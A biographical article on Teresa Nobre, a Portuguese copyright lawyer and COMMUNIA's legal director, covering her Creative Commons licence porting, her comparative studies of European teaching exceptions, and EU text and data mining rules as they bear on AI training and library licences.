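# Teresa Nobre: Portuguese copyright lawyer and legal director of COMMUNIA

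## Legal training, practice in Lisbon and Creative Commons Portugal

Teresa Nobre is a Portuguese copyright lawyer and the legal director of COMMUNIA, a European civil society group that works on copyright policy. Working from Lisbon, she adapted the Creative Commons licences, a set of free public licences for creative work, to Portuguese law. She later compared what teachers in different European countries may do with other people's texts, films and pictures. Both projects concern what people can do with a protected work without first asking its owner. For years that question mattered mostly to schools, libraries and museums, but it is now also relevant to the European rules on artificial intelligence, because developers train AI models on very large numbers of protected works.

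### Exclusive rights, exceptions and open licences

Suppose a football fan takes a photo of a match and posts it online, and a teacher wants to print it on a worksheet. Under Portuguese law, the photographer holds exclusive rights in the photo, so nobody else may copy, distribute, publicly show or rework it without permission. These rights generally last until 70 years after the photographer's death. Performers, record and film producers, and broadcasters hold similar "neighbouring rights", which usually last 50 years.

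The teacher can write to the photographer for permission and wait, or rely on a copyright exception if one applies. An exception lets people use a protected work for a stated purpose without the rightholder's permission. In *Utilização de licenças Creative Commons por instituições culturais*, an article for librarians and archivists, Nobre (2012) judged the Portuguese exceptions too narrow for society's needs. She noted that they come with conditions and that some require payment to the rightholder.

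The photographer may also have given permission in advance through an open licence. Creative Commons (CC), an American non-profit founded in 2001, offers six, all of which require users to credit the author. A licensor chooses one by deciding whether others may use the work commercially, and whether they may change it freely, change it only if they share the result on the same terms, or not change it at all. If the photographer chose the most permissive licence, CC BY, the teacher can print the picture, crop it and even sell the worksheet, as long as the worksheet credits the photographer.

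### Training and practice

Nobre completed a law degree at the University of Lisbon in 2003 and a postgraduate law degree (LL.M.) in intellectual property at the Munich Intellectual Property Law Center in 2009, according to *Teresa Nobre*, a short biography by Education International, the teachers' union federation. The University of Augsburg awarded the LL.M. in association with the Max Planck Institute for intellectual property law, the Technical University of Munich and George Washington University.

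According to the speakers' list for UTEN's 2011 *Creative Industries* workshop in Porto, Nobre was licensed to practise law in Portugal and worked as senior legal counsel to two Portuguese companies, one in information technology and one in music, and as a consultant to private and public bodies. The same list records that she had represented the Catholic University of Portugal the previous year in COMMUNIA, then a European research network on the digital public domain. Neither UTEN nor Education International names a law firm or gives the date of her admission to the bar.

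In a mailing-list thread among Creative Commons' European teams, Nobre (2012), in *EDRI*, wrote that she worked with artists and creative companies, mainly to protect their intellectual property. She called her approach defensive, meaning contracts and internal policies. When a client's copyright needed enforcing, she went to the civil courts. She had never had to use the criminal courts and would refuse to do so against a non-commercial use. At least part of her income therefore came from rightholders, though she later argued for users' rights.

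### Porting the licences to Portuguese law

Nobre translated and adapted version 3.0 of the Portuguese Creative Commons licences, according to Creative Commons' *Portugal*, the national team's page. Filipa Salazar Leite of the law firm Simmons & Simmons had translated the previous version, 2.5, which was the first for Portugal. It launched in Lisbon on 15 December 2006, and Creative Commons (2006) named Pedro Oliveira, José Rui Felizardo and Pedro Ferreira as project leads, with support from Salazar Leite.

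It is unclear when Nobre joined Creative Commons Portugal. A Creative Commons page dated 6 March 2008 lists her among four project leads and invites comments on a finished Portuguese draft of a 3.0 licence. But Creative Commons' *Roadmap pt* (2010), the work plan the team submitted in December 2010, schedules the translation of that licence for October 2010 and the public discussion for January 2011. The text of the 2008 page is therefore almost certainly newer than its date. Nobre was legal project lead by December 2010, and probably by that September, when the plan schedules the porting to begin. There is no stronger evidence for an earlier year.

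Porting means translating a CC licence and adapting it to one country's copyright law. Portuguese authors don't strictly need a ported licence. Creative Commons' *CC Portugal launches second localized suite of CC licenses* (2011) describes the international text as suitable for use anywhere, and porting as a way to reflect nuances of local law, build national teams and encourage people to adopt the licences. But Portuguese law contains rules that can cause problems for a standard text, and Nobre's article for librarians explains how the 3.0 licences dealt with them.

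Part of the job was choosing a term for everything the licences cover. This includes books and photographs, and also performances, recordings, films and broadcasts, which Portuguese law protects under separate headings. The Portuguese text calls all of them *trabalho*, a general word for a piece of work. Nobre said the word was chosen because it required fewer definitions and kept the text in line with other CC licences.

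Moral rights, the personal rights an author has in a work, needed more care. They include the right to be named and the right to object to distortions that harm the author's reputation, and in Portugal an author cannot sell them or give them up. The 3.0 text leaves them untouched. It also preserves the author's right to withdraw a work from circulation, which is hard to reconcile with open licensing. Because a CC licence lasts as long as the copyright, the text specifies that its termination terms cannot affect the right of withdrawal.

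Portuguese rightholders can normally manage their own rights, but for a few kinds of payment the law assigns this task to a collecting society, which gathers fees for all rightholders, including those who never joined it. A free licence has to specify what happens to those fees. Under the Portuguese 3.0 text, authors keep any fee that the law forbids them to give up, whichever of the six licences they choose. Authors who allow commercial use give up all the other fees, while those who allow only non-commercial use give up the other fees for that use and can still claim them for commercial use.

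Nobre did not think Portuguese law contained any fee of this last kind. The team wrote the clause anyway, in case others read the law differently or the law later changed.

CC announced the finished licences on 14 October 2011, nine months after the team's planned launch date, and credited Nobre with "the majority of the work". In the same announcement, CC described the suite as one of the last it would port. Around that time, CC's statistics showed some 311,000 licences for Portugal, which put the country 21st in the world, according to Nobre. Spain and the United States had about nine million each.

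### The levy bill of 2011

On 2 May 2011, five months before the launch, Portugal's Ministry of Culture published a bill proposing the kind of change that the fee clause provided for. The bill would revise the country's private copying levy, a charge on blank media and recording devices that compensates authors and performers for the copies people make for themselves. Article 5, as translated by the legal scholar Ana Ramalho in *A wolf in sheep's clothing* (2011), barred authors and performers from waiving their "equitable compensation" and voided any contract term to the contrary.

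Bloggers abroad read the proposal as a ban on free licences, reasoning that if authors could not waive payment, a licence that charges nothing would be void. TechnoLlama's *Is Portugal about to make Creative Commons illegal?* (2011) raised the question. Techdirt's *Portuguese Politicians Want To Make Creative Commons Illegal* (2011) assumed the answer was yes and complained that creators would no longer be able to release their own works freely.

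Ramalho's post on Wolters Kluwer's copyright blog showed why this was wrong. "Equitable compensation" in the bill meant only the private copying levy, so article 5 did not affect an author's other economic rights. Nobre had meanwhile argued that the bill was compatible with the 3.0 licences, because they let the licensor keep the right to collect royalties imposed by statute. An author who uses such a licence has not waived the levy, so there is no waiver for article 5 to void. Ramalho agreed. TechnoLlama also changed its position, adding a note that answered "NO" to the question in its title.

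The argument, as Ramalho summarised it, had a small gap. She wrote that the licences reserve these royalties "for commercial uses", but people who copy a song for themselves rarely do so commercially. The Portuguese 3.0 text closes this gap by reserving any fee that authors cannot waive, whatever the use. That text was still unpublished in May 2011, when the Portuguese licences on offer were the older 2.5 versions. Ramalho reported no argument from Nobre about those versions.

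Compatibility with CC was in any case the wrong thing to worry about, in Ramalho's view. She had three objections of her own:

- The bill mixed two kinds of right. Authors cannot waive moral rights for reasons that have to do with the person of the author, and she doubted that the same reasons hold for a levy on hard drives.
- It extended the levy to digital equipment that people mostly use for other things. The rates were €0.06 per gigabyte for USB sticks, €0.02 for external drives and €0.50 for devices that play compressed audio or video, mobile phones included. A phone with 32 gigabytes of storage would have carried a charge of €16.
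- It removed an exemption for certain non-profit cultural organisations, which she found an odd way to support culture.

Private copying came up again in August 2014 with a new proposal. The 1709 Blog (2014) reported complaints that the proposal left out cloud services, and said that the Portuguese authors' society and other collecting societies welcomed it.

### One Portuguese text for version 4.0

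With version 4.0, Creative Commons stopped adapting its licences to each country and moved to a single international text that national teams would only translate. The teams from Portugal and Brazil set out for the first time to produce a joint Portuguese-language translation, although the two countries use different legal vocabulary. Nobre was the only translator for Portugal, while Mariana Valente, Pedro Mizukami, Luiz Moncau and Eduardo Magrani worked for Brazil.

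Nobre and the Brazilians split the text in two and then revised each other's halves. According to Creative Commons' *BY-NC-SA 4.0 Translation Worksheet*, the Brazilians took the definitions and the grant of rights, and Nobre took sections 3 to 8, which include the duty to credit the author, database rights, liability, termination and the rules of interpretation. Each side gave up terms it preferred. In four places they could not agree, and Sarah Pearson, a colleague at CC, suggested printing both versions. File-sharing, for instance, appears in the worksheet as the Brazilian *compartilhamento digital de arquivos*, with the Portuguese *partilha de ficheiros* in brackets.

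Creative Commons' *Legal Tools Translation/4.0/Portuguese* dates the first draft of the Portuguese translation to July 2014, the public consultation to the following winter and publication to 20 June 2018, almost four years after the first draft. Creative Commons' *Portuguese Translation of 4.0 now available* (2018) counted it as the 18th translation of version 4.0 and put the number of Portuguese speakers at more than 220 million.

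The 4.0 text covers collecting societies with a general formula in which the licensor waives royalties "to the extent possible" and reserves them in all other cases, so the effect depends on what national law allows. Where an exception to copyright covers a use, the licence does not apply and the user can ignore its conditions. If Portuguese law already permitted the worksheet, the teacher with the football picture would not have to give credit under the licence, although the exception itself might require it.

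### Whether Creative Commons should take sides

Exceptions also came up in an argument Nobre had with colleagues in spring 2012. Jonas Öberg, CC's regional manager for Europe, had asked the national teams whether CC should work with European Digital Rights (EDRI), an umbrella body of campaign groups. Most early answers were favourable, but Gisle Hannemyr, public lead of CC Norway, objected.

Öberg (2012), in *EDRI*, quoted in full a message in which Hannemyr wrote that Creative Commons existed to supply licences, teach people how to use them and make sure they hold up in court under current law. In his view, SOPA and PIPA, two American bills against online piracy, and ACTA, an international agreement on enforcing intellectual property, fell outside that task, though members could campaign against them as individuals. He did not want to have to explain to a room full of artists why the people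 offering them licences were also fighting ACTA.

Alek Tarkowski, who led CC Poland, remembered the purpose differently. He wrote in *EDRI* (2012) that CC had been a movement for copyright reform from the start, and that it used voluntary tools because its founders had failed to change the law. He added that neutrality might win over some artists, but CC would lose its credibility with the digital rights movement. CC's corporate counsel, Diane Cabell, described the board's traditional test, under which advocacy may be appropriate when a policy might interfere with the licences or prevent people from using them.

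Nobre conceded that, as far as she knew, none of the three measures interfered with the licences, and that the discussion could end there if nothing else mattered to CC. But she had become legal lead partly because the licences could draw attention to the need for a more balanced law. At every talk she gave, someone asked about the limits of copyright or the obstacles that teachers and students face, and she would not have joined a project that forbade her to answer. She wanted CC to be ready to make statements, though not necessarily to campaign, on criminal penalties for non-commercial uses of protected works, restrictions on the internet in the name of copyright, and copyright exceptions.

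She argued the point about criminal law at greatest length. She argued that someone who copies a work for non-commercial purposes leaves the owner free to keep using and selling it. Nobre did not deny that artists and their industries lose money, but she considered prison an unfit way to make up for such losses, since any limit on a person's freedom should be a last resort. She would accept treating such copying as a misdemeanour at most, and only after gentler measures had failed. She suggested a levy on internet use as one such measure.

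Hannemyr, a writer and photographer, supported criminal penalties for what ACTA called piracy "on a commercial scale", and said that successful artists he knew did too. His test was how much someone copied, whereas Nobre's was why they copied, even on a commercial scale. Unlike her, he would therefore treat a large file-sharing site that earns nothing as a matter for the criminal courts.

Nobre had also assumed that CC officially favoured broader copyright exceptions and opposed government interference with the internet. Hannemyr (2012), in *EDRI*, hoped that it did neither. He thought some government interference was essential to keep network owners in check, and pointed out that CC drafts its licences to make the best use of existing exceptions. He warned that people who disliked CC's politics would become less willing to use its tools. Timothy Vollmer (2012) of CC headquarters, in *EDRI*,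 confirmed that CC had no official position on either matter. Vollmer (2012) later explained that formal positions have consequences for an American non-profit, including limits on lobbying, and that the national teams were free to express a wider range of views.

CC had, however, formally opposed SOPA and PIPA. Vollmer justified this by arguing that the bills would have harmed platforms built on CC licences, such as Wikipedia. Hannemyr (2012), in *EDRI*, had read both bills and found nothing to support this. When Vollmer also appealed to CC's vision of "realizing the full potential of the Internet", Hannemyr replied that a vision so broad would justify advocacy on almost anything online. His objection is fair, but it also weakens his own side's case, because once CC had taken a position on such loose grounds, it could hardly cite strict neutrality as its reason for silence on criminal penalties.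 Nobre held that having no standpoint is itself a standpoint, and Tarkowski agreed in a postscript that Vollmer (2012) quoted.

Copyright exceptions are harder to fit under the board's test than Nobre's other two subjects. Broader exceptions mean that fewer people need a licence, but they don't stop licences from working. CC would have had to accept Nobre's wider account of what the licences were for before calling for broader exceptions, and headquarters did not go that far. Anyone speaking for CC as a whole needed approval from headquarters first, while a national team could speak for itself. Two years later Nobre was coordinating a CC study of exceptions for education across Europe.

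## Comparing what teachers may lawfully do across Europe

The European Union's 2001 InfoSoc Directive (2001/29/EC) lists the 21 copyright exceptions that member states may have. Only one is mandatory, as Nobre noted in *Educational Licences in Europe* (2018). It covers the temporary copies that computers make automatically. Each country could decide whether to adopt the other 20, including the one for teaching.

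The EU's wording of the teaching exception is broad. Nobre (2017), in *15 educational uses in 15 EU countries*, a slide presentation for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), called it an optional "prototype". It is open to any user, technology and type of work, and people may use as much of a work as the purpose requires. The use must be non-commercial and pass the three-step test, a general safeguard against uses that conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the author's interests.

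Countries could have copied this text into their own laws, but many wrote narrower versions, and Denmark and Finland left most teaching uses to licences. Nobre examined the results in five studies between 2014 and 2022.

### A map of 44 states and a model from Portugal

The 2014 study grew out of work on open educational resources, teaching materials that anyone may reuse under an open licence. In a working paper for the European Open Edu Policy Project, Nobre compared the copyright exceptions that teachers in 44 European states could use to make such resources. In its announcement, the project asked whether a teacher with no legal background could work out alone which uses the law allows.

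According to the announcement, the differences between countries made open licences more important, but teachers could not rely on openly licensed material alone. The announcement credited Creative Commons with the argument that no licence, however well drafted, can achieve what broad copyright exceptions can.

Tarmo Toikkanen of Creative Commons Finland, who advised teachers on copyright, soon criticised the draft paper's comparative table as too lenient, in an exchange reproduced by Peiffer (2015) in *info on practical issues with L&E for education in Europe*. The table seemed to record a "yes" wherever a country had any provision for an activity, although most of the Finnish provisions covered only print and face-to-face teaching. Nobre replied that her spreadsheets noted such restrictions. But for lack of resources she had read only the statutes, and she conceded that interpreting them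 without case law or legal literature was "almost impossible". She had asked for corrections a year earlier and received hardly any.

Contributors to *Best Case Scenarios for Copyright* (2016), a COMMUNIA series that Nobre edited, looked for the best national versions of exceptions that EU law allows, so that other countries could copy them. They chose Estonia's exception for teaching, described in Nobre and Rammo's paper *Education in Estonia*, and Portugal's for "freedom of panorama", the right to photograph or film works in public places and share the results.

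The Portuguese provision dates from 2004 and closely follows the directive. It lets people use works made to stay permanently in public places, such as architecture and sculpture. In *Freedom of Panorama in Portugal*, Nobre concludes that the exception covers adapting a work as well as copying it, because the Portuguese code applies the word *utilização* ("use") to the author's whole exclusive right. She reads architecture and sculpture as examples only, so murals, graffiti and texts qualify too. She also includes interiors, because another article of the code defines a public place as one that offers access to the public, even for a fee. On her reading, anyone may use the exception without paying, even commercially, but must name the author where possible.

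"Permanently" is harder to interpret. Nobre thought that the author's intention when making or placing the work should determine whether it is permanent. In 2002 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered how an objective observer would perceive that intention, and refused to apply the German exception to photographs of the wrapped Reichstag, a temporary installation. No known Portuguese decision dealt with the provision, and Nobre found no legal literature on it. Her case for Portugal as a model therefore depended on her own reading of the text, and the EU's Court of Justice could impose a narrower one.

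The Portuguese legislature had not copied the directive's generous wording on teaching, and a year later Portugal was among the more restrictive countries in Nobre's largest European comparison.

### Fifteen everyday cases

In *Copyright and Education in Europe*, Nobre (2017) tested 15 everyday situations against the laws of 15 countries: Portugal, Spain, France, Italy, Malta, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Denmark, Finland, Estonia, Poland, the Czech Republic and Romania. She devised the situations with Alek Tarkowski and Olga Jurkowska of Centrum Cyfrowe, a Polish digital policy organisation, drawing on a 2016 European Commission study and interviews with teachers. For each situation and country, she recorded whether the law permits the use for free, permits it for payment, forbids it or is unclear. Natalia Mileszyk of Centrum Cyfrowe answered for Poland, and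 Nobre for the other 14 countries.

In one case, a group of students wants to perform a play at a school event in front of classmates, teachers and parents. The answers in four countries turn on different words:

- **Portugal:** No. The teaching exception limits how much of a work a school may use, and an entire play exceeds that limit.
- **United Kingdom:** No, because of the parents. A school performance is not "public", and so needs no permission, if the audience consists of teachers, pupils and others directly connected with the school's activities. The Act specifies that a person does not qualify "simply because he is the parent of a pupil". Without the parents, the students could perform the whole play.
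- **Estonia:** Uncertain. The law has a similar audience rule but expressly counts parents, guardians and caregivers as connected with the school. However, the performance must take place "in the direct teaching process", and Nobre was unsure whether a school event does.
- **Denmark:** No. The exception for performances in teaching leaves out dramatic works. The students could play a piece of music in class.

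Together, these answers include all four obstacles Nobre identified: the extent of the work (Portugal), the type of user (the United Kingdom), the act of use (Estonia) and the type of work (Denmark). The table gives her results for five other cases. "Permitted" includes uses that require payment.

| Case | Permitted | Not permitted | Obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoting an entire artwork in a presentation | 11 | 4 | Extent: France, Italy, Luxembourg, Romania |
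| Scanning a few textbook pages to show in class | 11 | 4 | Type of work: France, Germany. Act: Denmark, Finland |
| Playing a piece of music in class from a score | 11 | 4 | Extent: France, Luxembourg, Portugal, Spain. Type of work as well: France, Spain |
| Screening a film from a teacher's own DVD | 9 | 6 | Extent: France, Luxembourg, Portugal, Spain. Type of work: Denmark, Finland |
| Showing a short online video in class | 7 | 8 | Extent: France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Portugal, Spain. Act: Denmark, Finland |

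Limits on how much of a work may be used cause the most problems when the work is short or makes no sense in pieces. A rule that allows only "short quotations", as in France and Luxembourg, does little to help a student who wants to discuss a painting. Recording a television programme to show in class is even more of a problem, because eight countries forbid teachers to record the whole programme.

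The law can treat two uses differently even when students would notice no difference between them. In Italy and the Netherlands, showing a film in class does not count as a public performance, so a teacher may play an entire DVD. Streaming a video from a website involves a separate right, communication to the public, and both countries' teaching exceptions limit how much of the video a teacher may stream. Some laws also leave out translation. Denmark, Finland, Italy and Spain had no provision that let teachers translate part of a book for a class.

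Seven countries restrict at least some teaching uses to schools and other formal institutions: Germany, Italy, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Spain and the United Kingdom. The infographics that Nobre published with the report give the number as six. In Portugal, a schoolteacher may scan pages from an art book to show to pupils, but a museum educator needs permission to do the same for a visiting group.

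Only Spain forbids teachers to compile chapters from novels for a class, but Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy and Portugal allow it only in return for payment. Nobre objected that their laws treat a teacher's handout like a commercial anthology.

These counts describe statutes, and classroom practice may differ. Nobre acknowledged in a summary of the study that she analysed almost no case law and left out uses that schools may make under licences. The omission of licences matters most for Denmark and Finland, where a collective licence may well allow the textbook scan that the table lists as forbidden. The opposite problem arises in the United Kingdom, where the exception for scanning applies only when no licence is available.

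The result for online video is also stricter than it needed to be. The Court of Justice counts a communication as public only if, among other things, it reaches an indeterminate and fairly large number of people, so Nobre thought showing the video to a class might be lawful in all 15 countries. She still marked eight countries "no" rather than uncertain, to show what the national exceptions alone would allow.

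Nobre wrote the study to show the effects of narrow exceptions, and it supported COMMUNIA's RightCopyright campaign for a broader exception. The 15 cases are not a random sample of what teachers do, so we cannot estimate from the counts what share of ordinary teaching the law obstructs. The cases are better evidence that the same lesson can be legal in one country and illegal in another, which a few well-checked cases would be enough to show.

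### Licences instead of exceptions

If an exception is too narrow, a school may be able to buy a licence. In 2016 the European Commission proposed a mandatory teaching exception but would have let countries give priority to easily available licences. Nobre's 2018 study examined what schools would get under such licences by looking at ten agreements between collecting societies and public authorities in Finland, France and the United Kingdom. Nobre analysed the French and British agreements, and Nathalie Lefever of the Finnish research foundation Cupore analysed the Finnish ones.

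The role of licences differs from country to country. A British school needs a licence to copy extracts or record broadcasts if one is available and the school knows or should know about it. Otherwise, certain exceptions permit these uses. France has an exception for extracts but requires payment. The agreements set the amount and permit some additional uses. Finland has no general teaching exception and relies on extended collective licences, which also bind authors who never joined the collecting society.

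The fees per pupil were modest. The main British licence for books and journals cost £1.92 a year for a pupil aged 5 to 15 and £4.65 for one aged 16 to 18. In England the government bought licences centrally for 21,917 state schools with 7.8 million pupils, but it refused to tell Nobre the total cost, which it considered commercially sensitive. The French education ministry paid a fixed €1.7 million a year for the use of books, periodicals, printed music and visual art.

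Nobre objected mainly to the agreements' terms. All ten let rightholders check schools' compliance through records, audits or inspections, and only one protected the confidentiality of what they learned. The British licences also required schools to stop infringements by their own students. COMMUNIA's blog post *Education* listed other terms as unfair. Some schools could copy only works they owned or subscribed to, which ruled out a teacher's own book or one from a library, and some could not include links to outside websites in digital copies.

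Nobre argued that such terms result from unequal bargaining power. A school that can rely on an exception can turn down a bad licence, but where the licence overrides the exception, turning it down means giving up a use the law would otherwise allow. COMMUNIA suggested that this might explain why some of the worst terms were British, since the United Kingdom and Ireland were the only EU countries where licences prevailed over the teaching exception. But it admitted that ten agreements were too few for safe conclusions about the different systems.

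I̶n̶

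## From the 2019 Copyright Directive to legal director of COMMUNIA

Nobre carried out most of these comparisons for COMMUNIA. The name first belonged to a research network funded by the European Commission, which ran from September 2007 to February 2011, according to the Nexa Center, the Turin institute that coordinated it. An association under Belgian law then took over the name. Ermert and New (2011) reported in *New Brussels Lobbying Group Communia Works For A Stronger Public Domain* that the association launched in Brussels in June 2011 to do research and advocacy. It is a small organisation, with a core staff of three in 2024 and a grant from Arcadia, a charitable fund.

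"Public domain" usually means works that copyright no longer protects. COMMUNIA's *About* page defines it more broadly to include what people may do with protected works under open licences and copyright exceptions. By that definition, Nobre had been working on the public domain since she first adapted the Creative Commons licences.

Nobre took part in the old COMMUNIA network in 2010, but no source gives the year she joined the association. She edited a COMMUNIA series in 2016, and the programme of the 2018 Creative Commons summit lists her as the association's legal expert on copyright. Education International also names her as legal lead of the RightCopyright campaign but gives no dates, though her 2017 classroom study supported that campaign.

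According to COMMUNIA's staff profile of Nobre, also undated, she then coordinated its work on the new copyright directive across the EU. This was Directive (EU) 2019/790 on copyright in the Digital Single Market (the DSM Directive), adopted in April 2019. Countries had until 7 June 2021 to write it into national law, and COMMUNIA tracked their progress on a public website. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Commission took six countries, including Portugal, to the EU's Court of Justice for failing to report that they had written the directive into national law.

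The annual report for 2024 (COMMUNIA, 2025) lists her as legal director and describes the core staff as unchanged, so she probably held the post by the end of 2023.

### What the directive did for teachers

RightCopyright campaigned for a broader teaching exception while the EU was negotiating the directive. Article 5 removes some of the four obstacles that Nobre's classroom study had found in national laws.

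Every EU country must now let schools and universities use protected works digitally to illustrate teaching, to the extent that the non-commercial purpose justifies it. The institution must be responsible for the use, which may take place on its premises, at another venue, or on a secure network open only to its students and teaching staff. Teachers must name the source where possible.

Article 5's greatest improvement is that it covers showing and sharing a work online as well as copying it. A country can therefore no longer let teachers show a film on DVD but leave streaming out of its teaching exception altogether. A pupil abroad can also join the class, because the law treats use on the secure network as taking place in the school's country.

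The other obstacles remain in part. Article 5 sets no fixed limit on extracts, but the directive's preamble lets each country decide what proportion of a work teachers may use. Museum educators still need permission unless a school or university is responsible for the activity. Article 5 does not cover paper copies, which depend on the older, optional exception.

Article 5(2) also lets any EU country give licences priority, which Nobre had argued against in her 2018 study of school licences. A country may choose not to apply the exception, entirely or only for certain uses or types of work, such as textbooks and sheet music. It may do so only where suitable licences are easily available, and it must make sure that schools can find them. Before the directive, only the United Kingdom and Ireland had been using this option.

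### Two exceptions for text and data mining

Text and data mining (TDM) is the automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. A person can count how often a newspaper mentions refugees without asking permission, but a computer usually has to copy the articles first, and copyright restricts copying. The DSM Directive therefore contains two mandatory exceptions for copies made for TDM.

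| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may mine? | Research organisations, such as universities, and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums | Anyone, including companies |
| For what purpose? | Scientific research | Any purpose |
| With what access? | Lawful access, for example through a subscription or a freely available website | Lawful access |
| How long may they keep the copies? | As long as research requires, including to verify results, with appropriate security | As long as the mining requires |
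| Can rightholders opt out? | No | Yes, by expressly reserving their rights, for example in machine-readable form for works online |
| Can a contract forbid it? | No, such a term is unenforceable | Yes |

Suppose a university team wants to mine a newspaper archive to which its library subscribes. The university is a research organisation, the purpose is research and the subscription provides lawful access, so Article 3 applies and the newspaper cannot object. A software company with the same subscription must rely on Article 4, which lets the newspaper refuse by reserving its rights. The university may work with the company on the project, but it would not qualify under Article 3 if the company had decisive influence over it and got preferential access to its results.

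Article 3 does not require the research to be non-commercial. *Arts 3 and 4 of the CDSM Directive as regulatory interfaces* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2023) describes this as a deliberate choice, but found that seven out of ten publishers allowed mining only for non-commercial research.

The access condition causes more difficulty, because even a generous exception does not help researchers who cannot get past a paywall. *The paradox of lawful text and data mining*, an article on researchers' experience, argues that this requirement can make the exception unusable in practice.

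Neither article mentions generative AI. The Commission proposed the research exception in 2016, and the directive passed more than three years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. But training a language model involves copying a very large number of texts and automatically extracting statistical patterns from them, which closely matches the directive's definition of mining. COMMUNIA argued early on that the exceptions cover AI training. In its annual report for 2024, it wrote that the EU's 2024 AI Act had largely confirmed this reading, although some rightholders still disputed it.

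Peter Schoppert put the opposing case at a WIPO session on generative AI in 2024. The International Publishers Association's *SCCR 45 blog day 4 judgment day* reports him saying that the exceptions "were about extracting facts from a sea of text" and that the technology has since changed. He is probably right about what legislators had in mind, but they defined mining broadly. The definition gives patterns and trends only as examples of what mining may produce, and it does not exclude a model that later generates text.

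If training a model counts as mining, the rules in the table also apply to training. A university that trains a model for research can rely on Article 3 and ignore opt-outs, but a commercial developer can rely only on Article 4 and must respect them. This is why the technology for opting out later became contentious.

### Ten researchers and a glass cage

COMMUNIA's *Nobody puts research in a cage*, which Nobre edited with four others, contains interviews with people who do this kind of research. The second edition, from March 2024, draws on 2023 interviews with ten researchers: three in Sweden, two each in Italy and Poland, and one each in Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Slovenia. Their fields range from ancient Chinese literature to machine learning.

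The title comes from Jonas Ingvarsson, a literary scholar in Gothenburg who studies Swedish book reviews from 1906, 1956 and 2006. To read the 1956 newspapers, he had to go to the National Library in Stockholm and work in what he called a small glass cage with three terminals. Access cost 70,000 kronor in the first year and 35,000 each year after that. He could not take data in or out, and anyone who wanted to check his results had to buy access too.

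Others had trouble at different stages of their work:

- Mitar Milutinović, an AI researcher in Slovenia, wanted to train models on academic papers about AI, but many were behind paywalls. He also could not publish many of the datasets he had collected, because he was unable to confirm that he had the right to redistribute them.
- Rasa Bočytė, of the Netherlands Institute for Sound and Vision, said that her archive could usually share fewer than a hundred items with partners who develop AI. The material it could share freely was mostly television from the 1940s to the 1960s, which was often unsuitable.
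- Anamaria Dutceac Segesten, in Lund, had bought data from Twitter, Reddit and YouTube under agreements that did not let her show it to peer reviewers.
- Måns Magnusson, a statistician in Uppsala, had never considered many projects he would have liked to do, because he assumed they were impossible.

Article 3 would not have solved most of these problems. It gives nobody a right of access, so it does not let people elsewhere get past the paywall or use the library's terminals. It also covers copying but not "communication to the public", which includes making a work available online. Article 3 therefore lets Bočytė's archive mine its own recent programmes, but not put them online for a partner in another country. The editors called for a mandatory EU exception for research in general, which would cover sharing and apply across borders.

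They acknowledged that the sample was not representative, but still called the interviews "strong evidence" for global copyright reform. Interviews with ten people cannot show how common these problems are, and copyright exceptions would not fix all of them. The interviews are more useful for showing the limits of the existing exception. *Towards a European Research Freedom Act*, an academic reform proposal, draws on wider empirical data and also finds that barriers to access and restrictions on use impede researchers.

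### Contracts that forbid mining

Even when researchers have lawful access, their library may have signed a licence that forbids text and data mining. Under Article 7(1) of the directive, such a term is unenforceable against anyone who relies on Article 3. Nobre was surprised to find publishers using these terms anyway.

Because library licences are usually confidential, COMMUNIA invited licensing managers from European libraries to a closed meeting in Brussels in February 2025. Participants could not attribute what others said, and the Commission attended as an observer. Libraries also supplied clauses that they considered unfair. In *Unfair licensing practices*, Nobre (2025) reported that publishers had been pushing since 2023 to ban the use of e-books and e-journals with AI systems, and had begun to insist on banning text and data mining as well. One clause prohibited browsers with AI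 features.

Publishers can get around Article 7(1) by choosing the law that governs the licence. If a Finnish library signs a contract under American law, it may be unable to rely on Article 7(1) to void the ban. In her Geneva talk, *Unfair Licensing Practices in the Library Sector*, Nobre (2025) said that a choice-of-law clause was enough to circumvent EU law. In her article, she wrote more cautiously that it may be enough if none of the safeguards in the Rome I Regulation applies. That regulation contains the EU's rules on which country's law governs a contract. One safeguard preserves mandatory EU rules when everything else about the deal is in the EU, but this would not normally help a library that buys from an American publisher.

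Nobre proposed making the research exception an "overriding mandatory provision", which EU courts would apply regardless of which law the contract names. US courts would not have to apply it.

The University of California (2024) described similar pressure from publishers in the United States. Its libraries reported that every American court to have considered copying for computational research had found it to be fair use, but that publishers were asking libraries to give up such uses or pay extra for them. The United States has no general equivalent of Article 7(1), so fair use is of limited help to a library that has given it up by contract.

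The bans also come with penalties. Libraries used to avoid liability if they took reasonable steps, such as checking users' identities and telling them the licence terms. Nobre said that in the past year publishers had begun offering licences that made libraries liable for whatever their users did. One clause let the publisher decide "at its sole discretion" that the library had breached the terms, and end the contract without a refund. A licensing manager described publishers cutting off an entire campus because of one user's alleged misuse. FinELib, a Finnish library consortium, had held licences with the American Chemical Society for 25 years, but negotiations for 2025 failed over liability.

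The FinELib case is public, but most of the other evidence comes from libraries that chose which clauses to submit, so that evidence cannot show how common the terms are. Nobre's statement in Geneva that "all the contracts" now ban mining is too strong, at least for 2023, when most publishers in the Kluwer Copyright Blog's comparison still allowed mining for non-commercial research. Her article cites Ana Lazarova's separate study of 100 licences, then unpublished, which found the same trends.

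Publishers also have a legitimate concern that a student who uploads a licensed textbook to a commercial chatbot may be giving a copy to a company that has no licence. Article 3 does not obviously cover that, and Nobre wrote only that "many" of the prohibited uses are protected. But this concern hardly justifies banning an ordinary browser or making a library pay for conduct it could not have prevented.

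### Arguing for exceptions at WIPO

Nobre gave that talk alongside her work at WIPO, where she represents COMMUNIA as an observer. WIPO's Standing Committee on Copyright and Related Rights (SCCR) discusses new international copyright rules. According to the Centre on Knowledge Governance's *Analysis of Agenda Items for WIPO SCCR 48* (2026), the committee has worked on a treaty to protect broadcasters since 1998 and on exceptions for libraries, education and research since 2004. In 2012 WIPO's member states told it to work towards an international legal instrument on exceptions. The following year they adopted the Marrakesh Treaty, which helps people with print disabilities, but many richer countries then opposed any further text.

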